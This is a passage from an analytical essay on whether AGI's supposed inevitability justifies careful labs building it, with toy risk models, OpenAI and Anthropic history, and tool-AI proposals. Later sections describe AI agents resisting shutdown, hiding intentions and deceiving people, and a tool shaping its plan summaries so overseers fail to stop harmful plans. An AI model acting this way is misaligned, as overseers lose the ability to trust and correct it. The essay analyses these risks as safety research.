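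The inevitability premise requires only that at least one developer, customer or thief with access to an AGI runs it as an agent. Turning a tool into an agent is cheap and often profitable, so this is very likely if many people have access to an AGI and nothing prevents them from doing it. It is less certain if only two or three closely watched companies have one.

Profits also depend on law and on customers. Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop companies from adopting agents in some fields, though the pressure to use them would remain. If companies had to pay for all the damage their agents caused, some would prefer tools. Customers have so far been quicker to adopt agents than to profit from AI. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from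 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The most profitable agents might be less ambitious than the ones in the Institute's argument. Most firms would like an agent that finishes its task, respects its limits and stops, which may be one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But companies can misjudge what they have built, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. The buyers who care most about speed, such as trading firms and armies, also have the most to gain from giving an agent a broad goal and few restrictions.

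## Whether a careful developer should build a safe agent first

A careful developer who believes that AGI is coming regardless still has to decide whether to help build it. The usual argument for joining in is that the first AGI will be safer if careful people make it. This is a claim about counterfactual effect, or how an act changes what would otherwise have happened. It can be false even if AGI is inevitable, because a new developer may speed up the race even if it wins.

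### From the Singularity Institute to Anthropic

The Singularity Institute considered building a Friendly AI itself. In October 2013, after the Institute had become MIRI, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next step was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible (Open Philanthropy, 2013). MIRI never built an AGI, so it never put its version of the argument into practice.

Sam Altman acted on this argument in 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message he sent Elon Musk on 25 May. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with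 a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied the same evening that it was probably worth a conversation, and they launched OpenAI that December.

Altman did not explain in his email why a group other than Google would be safer. He gave some reasons in June, when he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board to consent before anything that might endanger humanity was released, according to emails that OpenAI later published. Musk also worried about who would control a working AGI. He wrote in February 2016 that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

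Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different main reason for building advanced AI: safety researchers need to study it. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need such models to prove it. The essay only implies that AI is coming anyway. Anthropic expects progress to continue, and says that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries but has to prepare for what it expects.

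Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, calls Anthropic's strategy "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The document states the arrival of powerful AI as a condition, but Business Today (2026) reported it as Anthropic's belief. Karnofsky, who rejected the Institute's argument in 2012, was among the main contributors to the document.

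### A model of entry

A simple model shows what the argument requires. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let rₒ be the chance of disaster if one of the existing developers builds the first AGI, and rₘ the chance if the newcomer does. The newcomer finishes first with probability w. By entering, it also makes the race faster, which adds a to the risk. If AGI is certain, the risk without the newcomer is rₒ. With the newcomer it is:

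(1 − w)rₒ + wrₘ + a = rₒ − w(rₒ − rₘ) + a

Entering therefore lowers the risk only if w(rₒ − rₘ) is greater than a. Suppose the newcomer has a 20% chance of winning, the chance of disaster is 50% if others win and 30% if the newcomer wins, and the faster race adds 2 percentage points to the risk. The benefit is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points. Subtracting the 2 points added by the faster race leaves a net reduction of 2 points, so the risk falls from 50% to 48%.

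That small gain can disappear if AGI is likely but not certain, because the newcomer may make it more likely. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI without the newcomer and a 90% chance with it, the risk rises from 40% (0.8 × 50%) to 43.2% (0.9 × 48%). On these numbers, entry lowers the risk only if the chance of AGI stays below 83.3%.

The model also relies on the assumption that the first AGI determines whether there is a disaster. If the newcomer builds a safe one and somebody else then builds an unsafe one, the newcomer has only postponed the disaster. Suppose a safe AGI has a 50% chance of stopping later unsafe ones, and the risk from the remaining developers is still 50% if it doesn't. The chance of disaster after the newcomer wins is then 30% + 70% × 50% × 50%, or 47.5%, and entering raises the total risk to 51.5%. The Institute's Friendly AI was supposed to prevent all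 rivals, but a company that sells a safe AGI to customers needs a different answer to this problem.

But the model leaves out the benefit that Anthropic emphasizes, which is that its research could make other developers' AGI safer. If the research made every other developer's AGI 3 percentage points safer, the total risk would fall from 50% to 49% even if Anthropic had no chance of finishing first. If Anthropic also had a 20% chance of finishing first, the risk would fall to 45.6%. This benefit is a better argument for entry than the hope of winning, but only if other developers use the research. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak asks why they would take any notice of it. He finds no discussion in the essay of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

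The research also doesn't necessarily require a company to lead the field. Anthropic argues that access to another company's finished model isn't enough, because researchers must develop models themselves to examine their internal workings or change their training. That is a reason to stay close to the frontier, but a company could do that while slightly behind it.

### How safe the careful developer's AGI would be

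Karnofsky's main objection to the Institute's plan was that rₘ was very high. He imagined that the Institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He thought that if the Institute then switched the AGI on, there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as if nobody had tried to make it Friendly.

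Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He relied mainly on the intuition that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results. He also quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, on how cryptographers, even after decades of practice, sometimes prove that a system is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky added that programmers might specify their values exactly and discover that those values were catastrophic. He also thought the AGI might have good goals but a flawed model of the world, and that the flaw might emerge only after it had made large changes.

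With rₘ at 90% and the other numbers unchanged, entering raises the risk from 50% to 60%. But this assumes that other developers' systems would be much safer than a Friendly agent. Karnofsky could assume this because he expected developers to be able to build tools, but someone who expects agents built carelessly cannot. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* replied that failing to try hard for Friendliness is even worse, because the result is then almost certainly unfriendly. If careless developers were certain to cause a disaster, a newcomer with a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of success if it won would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, before accounting for a faster race. So the 90% estimate is an objection to building a Friendly agent only if something safer would otherwise be built. Otherwise, it is a reason to expect very little from the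 attempt.

Some commenters thought a bungled attempt might be worse than none. An AI with almost the right goals could keep people alive in conditions worse than death, whereas one with unrelated goals would kill them. One commenter suggested that the easiest way to make the first kind would be to attempt a Friendly AI and get the sign of something wrong. The model treats all disasters as equally bad, so it misses this danger. If one in ten of the newcomer's failures were ten times as bad as extinction, its 30% chance of failure would be as bad as a 57% chance of extinction, and the world would be better off with the careless developers. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how common such failures would be.

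Karnofsky was criticizing a single launch with no experiments beforehand. AI companies now train a series of models, test each one and change their methods, so his figure doesn't apply directly to them. In its essay, Anthropic agrees with him that progress depends on constant contact with evidence. It also accepts that some problems may appear only when an AI is capable enough to deceive people, so earlier tests could miss them.

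Anthropic does not claim to know how difficult the problem is. Its essay describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods are nearly sufficient, pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make advanced AI safe, and intermediate ones. A careful developer makes little difference at either extreme, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Scenario | Risk if others win | Risk if the newcomer wins | Benefit when w = 0.2 |
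|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Intermediate | 50% | 20% | 6 points |
| Pessimistic | 95% | 91% | 0.8 points |

If the three scenarios are equally likely, the average benefit is about 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the intermediate one. A faster race that added 2 points would cancel most of that benefit. Anthropic writes that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to sound the alarm and help stop the development of dangerous AI. That would be valuable, but the company would have to recognize the scenario in time, and it warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot.

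### Whether careful developers can keep up

The more a newcomer does to make its AGI safe, the less likely it is to build AGI first, because precautions take time. A team that insists on a design it can prove safe must also reject designs it could build faster. MIRI had this handicap and far less money than its competitors.

Suppose that a newcomer as careless as its rivals would have a 20% chance of winning the race to AGI, and that this chance falls linearly to zero as the newcomer takes every possible precaution. Suppose also that if a rival won, its AGI would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

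| Chance that the newcomer's AGI causes a disaster | Chance that it finishes first | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 16% | 1.6 points |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

If a newcomer's entry speeds up the race enough to add 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, entry reduces the total risk only when the newcomer's own AGI has between about a 14% and a 36% chance of causing one. A more careful company would win too rarely to make up for the added risk, and a less careful one would be too similar to its rivals. Even at the best level of care, entry lowers the total risk by only half a percentage point.

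A straight-line trade-off between safety and performance may be too pessimistic, because some safety work also makes products better. Anthropic gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. The conflict is sharper for precautions that customers never notice, such as months of extra testing or a decision not to train a model.

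Companies founded on concern about safety have started behind and caught up, so such a company can win. When OpenAI began, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", yet within five years they had built GPT-3, the most capable language model of its time. Anthropic started later and also reached the frontier.

It is harder to know whether such a company will stay as careful as its founders intended. In June 2015 Altman wanted to reduce conflicts of interest by giving OpenAI's researchers a financial reward unrelated to what they built. OpenAI's leaders then concluded that AGI would need far more resources than they had imagined. The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Musk backed a change to a for-profit business and insisted that it raise billions to be relevant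 beside Google, according to emails that the company released during its legal dispute with him (Fortune, 2024). Investors who provide that much money expect a company to sell something, usually soon.

Matuschak makes the same complaint about Anthropic. He argues that its founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to accelerate, and that the company's essay doesn't explain why they would resist. *Claude's Constitution* describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Both effects may be real, but a founder who estimates rₘ from the values of the first ten employees will probably put it too low, since the company that eventually builds AGI will have thousands of employees and large debts to its investors.

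### Whether newcomers speed up the race

OpenAI's first months show how a newcomer can intensify competition. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everybody joining OpenAI, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later wrote that OpenAI had raised every salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months after the launch, he asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

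These emails are good evidence that people who feared AGI helped drive up researchers' pay. They are weaker evidence that this will make AGI arrive sooner, since higher pay may mostly have moved the same people between laboratories.

The research itself probably mattered more. In 2019 several people who later founded Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a language model will improve with more size, data and computing power. The same team then led the work on GPT-3. Their results gave companies a reason to spend vastly more on training. Google researchers had published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017, so another group might have done the same work a year or two later.

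Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such chatbots by a few months at most, which supports its view that abstaining achieves little. But OpenAI, which ended the delay, had also been founded to make AI safer, so the episode is weak evidence that safety-minded newcomers don't speed up the race.

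OpenAI's early openness may have added to the danger in another way. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research could increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, since open research could help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware. In the meantime he thought sharing everything was right, at least for recruiting. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

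The harm from a faster race depends on what people would have done with the extra time. If each additional year of preparation would reduce the risk by 2 points, a newcomer that brings AGI forward by one year cancels half of the 4-point benefit in the original example, and one that brings it forward by two years cancels all of it.

The argument also gets weaker each time somebody uses it. The first careful newcomer competes only with careless developers, but the next may win a race the first would have won. If half the existing developers are already as careful as the newcomer, with a 30% chance of disaster, and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is 40%. The benefit of entering is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, which only offsets the added risk from the faster race. This problem arises in practice because people who accept the argument tend not to trust each other's companies.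 OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, some of their employees left to start Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) reported that by then Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not wipe out humanity, which both agreed AI could do.

### Building agents while they are weak

Some people who expect agents to be built regardless conclude that developers should build them early. Language models can become good at planning and forecasting without having goals of their own. Once somebody builds an agent, it can use the best planner available. So the longer people put off building agents, the more capable the first ones will be.

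If planners double in ability every year, the first agents will have planners twice as good as today's if they appear after one year, and 16 times as good if they appear after four. If people build agents early, they will see the first harmful behaviour in systems they can still switch off. The argument resembles an older worry about a "hardware overhang", in which programmers discover how to build AGI only after computers have become so cheap that the first one can immediately run very fast or in many copies. Supporters of building agents early would ideally speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners.

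This plan addresses one of Karnofsky's complaints, since it replaces a single untested launch with years of trial and error. But it requires agents to improve while progress on planners slows, and a lone developer can usually bring about only the first. The developer's methods will also remain in use as models improve. A program that lets a weak model browse the web and run code will do the same for a much stronger model, often without any changes.

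Lessons from weak agents may also be misleading. If an agent can't deceive its operators, they will never catch it doing so, and they may conclude that its successors are honest. The same difficulty led Anthropic to study large models instead of small ones.

Companies have to some extent already tried building weak agents first, though for commercial reasons and without slowing their models down. Early agents mostly failed in harmless ways, by getting stuck or making mistakes in code. The later attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning but not a catastrophe, and it led OpenAI to pause some of its work. This somewhat supports the case for encountering dangerous agents before they are overwhelmingly capable. But agents that can break into another company are no longer weak, which suggests that the time for building weak agents first has largely passed.

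### "If I don't, someone else will"

In the model of entry, an act's merit depends only on the difference it makes. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this standard is enough when several people could cause the same harm.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover distinguishes an act that makes no difference from one that makes a difference too small to notice. To show that small differences count, he describes 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each of whom has a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes a whole bowl, each has clearly harmed one person. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can detect what any one bandit did, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover argues that a bandit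 who contributes one-hundredth of a noticeable loss to each of 100 people has done as much harm as one who stole a bowl.

An AI company that speeds up the race slightly is like one of the bandits. If ten such companies together raise the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, each is responsible for about 2, even if nobody could detect its share. Dividing the harm doesn't help with the case of the weapons scientist, because a replacement would do all the same work. In that case, Glover recommended looking for side effects. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and accepting may make the work seem respectable. He also considered Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that a person should have no part in an evil even if it will happen anyway. Glover was reluctant to treat this as an absolute rule, because people who care only about avoiding wrongdoing themselves may let others suffer.

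A scientist's decision to join or leave an AI company could have large side effects. Colleagues are more likely to think the work is acceptable when a respected scientist joins, and less likely to after a well-known resignation. People believe that somebody else will build AGI partly because many others have already acted on that belief.

Derek Parfit (1984) went further in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed on its own. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they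 had all acted differently.

Suppose five companies each correctly believe that the other four will build a dangerous AGI. No company can prevent the disaster by withdrawing alone, but all five could prevent it by withdrawing together. On Parfit's view, they are jointly responsible, and none of them can excuse itself by arguing that AGI will be built regardless.

Parfit did not think everybody involved in an inevitable harm acts wrongly, though. In another of his examples, somebody has tricked a person into drinking poison that will kill them painfully within minutes. A bystander can save a second person's life, but only by an act that will kill the poisoned person immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the bystander should do it. The bystander acts only because the victim is already dying, so the poisoner alone could have prevented the death.

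Careful developers would presumably see themselves as the bystander. The comparison holds only if they would stop building AGI when everyone else did, since otherwise they are more like the second person with a gun. They must also know the harm is coming, not make it more likely, and save lives by being involved. The bystander meets these conditions by stipulation, but a company has to estimate whether it meets them, and its estimates will be uncertain and probably too favourable to itself.

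Anthropic doesn't use inevitability as an excuse in this sense. *Claude's Constitution* says that a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, but that the company takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless. It also acknowledges that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. Accepting responsibility is more honest than blaming competitors, but it doesn't show that the strategy is a good one.

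### Anthropic's pause commitment

A promise to stop under certain conditions would help distinguish a careful newcomer from its rivals. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. It made these commitments that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead centres on safety plans, which Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and risk reports.

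This change follows from the argument for entering. A company that stops while its rivals continue gives up much of its chance of finishing first and some of the income that pays for its research. The rivals might not slow down at all. If Anthropic's AGI would be safer than theirs, its pause could increase the total risk, and it would be odd to join the race for safety and then let less careful developers win it. A company with a long lead, however, can pause without losing its place.

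But the benefit of winning depends on the difference between rₒ and rₘ, which is smallest when the newcomer lacks adequate safeguards. If its AGI would be as dangerous as anybody else's, winning has no benefit. Continuing could still make sense if the newcomer's inadequate safeguards were better than its rivals', or if it needed to remain among the leading developers to do safety research later. Both claims are about particular models at particular times, so outsiders need evidence for them each time the newcomer decides to continue.

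The new policy drops the old pledge in close races, where it was most valuable because the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). If two leading companies adopt the same rule and neither has a significant lead, neither will pause, however worried both are.

The change also fits a broader complaint about the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The critic also doubts that the company's governance will hold up under pressure, and advises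 employees to treat Anthropic more like an ordinary AI company. This is an opponent's account of what people understood from private conversations, but the loss of the pause commitment is on the public record.

Anthropic can still choose to stop some of its work, as it did for several weeks in the summer of 2026, but competitors and the public could rely more on a promise. Anthropic could promise to pause whenever its main rivals verifiably did the same. It would lose little ground in the race by doing so, and the promise would show that the company, like Parfit's bystander, was building AGI only because others were.

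## Whether to build a non-agent AI instead

A careful developer could build a tool AGI instead of an agent. But if other developers will build agents anyway, a harmless tool reduces the danger only if it affects those agents. It might do so in three ways. People might find tools so useful that they no longer want agents. Researchers might use a tool to learn how to make agents safe before anyone builds a dangerous one. Or a tool might check what other people's agents are about to do and block harmful actions.

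A non-agent AI has to meet different requirements as a substitute for agents, a research assistant, or a check on agents. A substitute has to satisfy almost everyone who could build an agent. A research assistant has to be ready early, but only one laboratory needs to have it. A check can arrive after the agents, but it protects people only from agents whose owners install it. In every role, people need to be able to trust the tool's answers, and whether they could was the main dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky.

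### Print the plan, then inspect it

Karnofsky had the research role in mind in 2012 when he claimed that a tool AGI could help people think about Friendly AI so well that it would make all earlier safety theory "moot". He said people could see its reasoning and predictions, and could safely test any goal they were thinking of giving to an agent. In his emails with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he suggested that even a narrow program might be enough, such as a "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy but did it better than any person. He thought it was probably a waste of time to produce knowledge that would be useful only once AGI was near, because by then somebody would have a tool that could produce it much faster.

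If a tool makes research 50 times as fast, ten years of theory done beforehand would save its owner only about ten weeks. That hardly matters if nobody else is close to building AGI, but it could matter a great deal in a race. Karnofsky told Tallinn that if he were the greedy owner of a tool AGI, he would expect a lead of at least a week, which would be plenty of time to gain an insurmountable advantage. If so, theory that saves ten weeks is valuable. His claim is much stronger if the tool's first owners also have time to use it.

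In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how developers might work with such a tool. His example was AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Nobody can run AIXI in full, so Karnofsky imagined that somebody had found an efficient approximation. The developers would then go through a cycle:

1. Write a program that computes the best policy for a given goal, prints it in a form people can read and answers questions about its effects. Leave out any instructions for carrying it out.
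2. Run the program and examine the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for example by changing the goal, and run it again.
3. When the policy looks safe and desirable, carry it out by some other means.
4. Repeat until the program reliably produces safe policies, then consider automating more of the process.

This gives developers the trial and error that Karnofsky found missing from the Institute's plan. He would have handled self-improvement similarly, by letting a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. The last step of the cycle shows that he saw tools partly as a way to reach a safe agent by experiment, and was not asking people to give up agents for good.

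### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get past the first step. AIXI predicts its own future sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and its designers can't tell what any of them represents. One program might model the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise, so a printout would mean nothing to the reader. Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI only because its definition was precise. He pointed out that nobody could follow the raw calculations of Google Maps either, yet it displays a route anybody can understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its programmers had good ways of finding out, but he had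 not looked into it.

Even a readable plan may be impossible to check. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky gives the example of asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more powerful tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but biologists might be unable to confirm the prediction by reasoning.

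People can sometimes test what they can't understand, though. Biologists could make the protein and try it on cells, then on animals. But nobody could run a small trial of a plan to launch a superintelligent agent or reorganise the world's governments. Karnofsky's cycle therefore works best for plans that are easy to try and reverse, and worst for the ones the Institute worried about most.

The tool would also need to understand its user well enough to know which effects to mention. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by erasing everybody's music. A list of every file the plan would change is too long to read, and a short summary is safe only if it mentions the loss of the music. To know to include that, the tool has to know that people value music. Karnofsky had hoped to avoid the problem of giving an AI human values, but part of that problem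 remains because the tool has to decide what belongs in a summary.

Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, thought that summarizing the tool's plans was nearly the whole problem. A plan to kill everyone would look like a long list of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician and type certain commands, and the reader would have to rely on the tool's account of where they led. If the tool ranked its summaries by whether people in the future would agree that they were accurate, a plan that altered people's minds to make them agree would rank highly. Developers couldn't fix this by comparing different summaries of a plan, because they wouldn't know what the plan did. They could check summaries of simple problems, but a method that works on those might fail on a plan that would transform the world.

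Armstrong also noticed that if people carry out a tool's plans, the highest scores will go to plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one by one. People following the same plan from a tool would become suspicious after a death or two and stop, so the tool would give it a low score. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent. One reader objected that he was assuming a tool whose workings nobody could see, and suggested that people could monitor a simple AI, which would monitor a more complex one, and so on. This helps only if each monitor can understand the system it monitors.

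Yudkowsky also replied that designing a tool AGI takes the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent. Both need a model of the world, some understanding of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans among far too many to examine. The search alone could require original research. For example, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and researchers took another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to invent its own methods and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

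This is a good answer to Karnofsky's suggestion that the Institute's work would be wasted if people built tools. It is weaker as an objection to tools, because experts who could build either kind of system would still have a reason to choose the safer one. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that this was so obvious that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it.

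### When an accurate report causes the harm

Yudkowsky used a simplified version of an example from Viliam_Bur, a Less Wrong reader, in which a tool does harm by giving an accurate report. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool outputs a forecast, which it rates as 99.999% reliable, that the patient will inevitably die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, as the tool predicted. The forecast was correct, and it also met the patient's request by getting rid of the disease at no cost.

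Suppose that the best treatment costs $20,000 and works 60% of the time. If the tool scores each possible report by what happens after the patient reads it, the hopeless forecast scores higher than a description of the treatment, because it removes the disease with certainty and at no cost. Requiring the report to be accurate doesn't help, since reading the forecast makes it come true. Other scoring rules fail too. If only a good outcome counts, the tool may report something false because the patient will act on it and recover. If the patient's happiness counts, the highest-scoring report may be one that persuades the patient to take drugs.

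Karnofsky's sketch of a tool seems to avoid this, because it scores treatments instead of reports and leaves the display to a fixed procedure. Causing despair isn't on the list of treatments, so it can't get the top score. A reader of *Tools versus agents* drew the same distinction, writing that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would score highest, and doesn't try to raise the score through its report.

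Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan. People explaining something difficult usually consider how the listener will understand different words and choose the ones that will work. A program that did this would be choosing words for their effect on the listener, and somebody would have to specify which effects were acceptable. So the disagreement is largely about whether a program can explain things well without aiming at such an effect. The example doesn't prove that every tool would have this problem, but it shows that "just report the best plan" is an incomplete design.

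### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that best serves its user's goal, whereas a Scientist AI would only explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

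The non-agent AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities. Suppose two theories about a new chemical fit the data. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 1% risk of injury, and the other has a 30% chance and implies an 80% risk. The inference machine combines them to get a risk of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 25%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%, and someone who trusted that answer might be badly hurt.

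Bengio and colleagues want the system to have no goals because they think nobody knows how to give an AI safe ones. People can't describe what they want without leaving loopholes, and a more capable agent is better at finding them. Even if the developers state a goal perfectly, the AI may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during training. Whatever its goal, an agent is usually more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gains more control over its surroundings, so it may resist people who try to stop it, or hide its intentions until they can't. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing models have deceived people in pursuit of a goal. A system that doesn't prefer one future to another would have no reason to deceive anyone.

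Developers currently train models to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie, and then reward them for success or for answers that people like. A Scientist AI would instead be trained towards the probabilities that follow from its data, and its training would not depend on what its answers did in the world. In theory there is only one correct set of probabilities, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, and agents to become more dangerous. But the system is guaranteed to reach the correct probabilities only in the limit of unlimited computing power. A real system would approximate them, and the remaining errors might matter.

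They also propose a way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. People could ask the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast would then ignore its own effect on votes. In the disease example, the patient would learn their chance of survival in a world where they never saw the answer, so the system couldn't make a hopeless forecast accurate by causing despair. The patient might still despair at an honest forecast, but the system wouldn't have chosen the forecast because of that effect. This method makes some answers less useful, since a government that asks whether a bank will fail may need to know what will happen after it publishes the answer.

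Bengio and colleagues argue that a non-agent AI could also choose good experiments for scientists, using only probabilities. If two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of a positive result while the other gives 10%, a positive result raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. If both theories predict the same result, the experiment leaves their probabilities unchanged. The system can rank possible experiments by how much it expects them to change the probabilities, and people can run them. This partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn more because they can choose what to study, though people would still run the experiments more slowly than a machine could.

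The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a report on a working system. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to pursue it. To support the plan, LawZero would need to show that a Scientist AI gives reliable probabilities on questions unlike those in its training data, and that a very capable version doesn't develop goals of its own. A small prototype could provide some evidence about reliability but much less about hidden goals, because the danger is supposed to come from systems clever enough to conceal them.

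### As a substitute for agents

A tool with no goals can still supply the intelligence for an agent that has goals. Tallinn imagined a simple program that repeatedly queried a tool about which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Bengio and colleagues concede that a person could turn a Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, and say that preventing this would require security, laws and further technical safeguards.

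This is a serious problem for the substitute role. In the earlier example of thirty groups that are each 10% likely to build an agent, a good tool might satisfy most of the demand for agents and cut each group's chance to 2%. The chance that anybody builds one would fall from 96% to 45%. But if the tool also made building an agent so easy that 300 groups could do it, the chance would rise to 99.8%. The substitute works only if it reduces the demand for agents by more than it spreads the ability to build them. Its owner could help by keeping the tool on its own computers and refusing suspicious requests, but the owner might want an agent itself. Agents are faster and need less supervision, so some of the demand would remain.

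Tallinn gave the whole scenario less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. It required that the first AGI be a tool, that its calculations have no harmful side effects and that nobody use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position, but was close enough for their purposes. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only 51%.

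A tool can also be dangerous without becoming an agent. In 2011, Karnofsky worried more about a person using a tool to take over the world than about someone connecting one to a program with a foolish goal. He wrote that "the first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins."

Bengio and colleagues hope, more modestly, that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. The earlier stag hunt shows how this could work. In that game, a developer had to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it was worth doing the same. Suppose a safe tool adds 0.5 to the payoff for holding back, whatever the rival does, and adds nothing for a developer that already has agents. The threshold then falls to 25%. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the same tool wouldn't change the developer's choice, because it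 would have to add more than 1 before any level of trust could persuade a developer to hold back. A tool could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but would be unlikely to replace one.

### As a research assistant

The objection that tools easily become agents is less damaging here, because one responsible laboratory could use a tool privately. The main difficulty is time. If rivals can turn their own tools into agents within days, the laboratory has only as long as its lead over them. If research ran at 50 times the normal speed, a one-year lead would allow 50 years of safety research, and a one-week lead about one year. Work that depends on training and testing new models would go more slowly.

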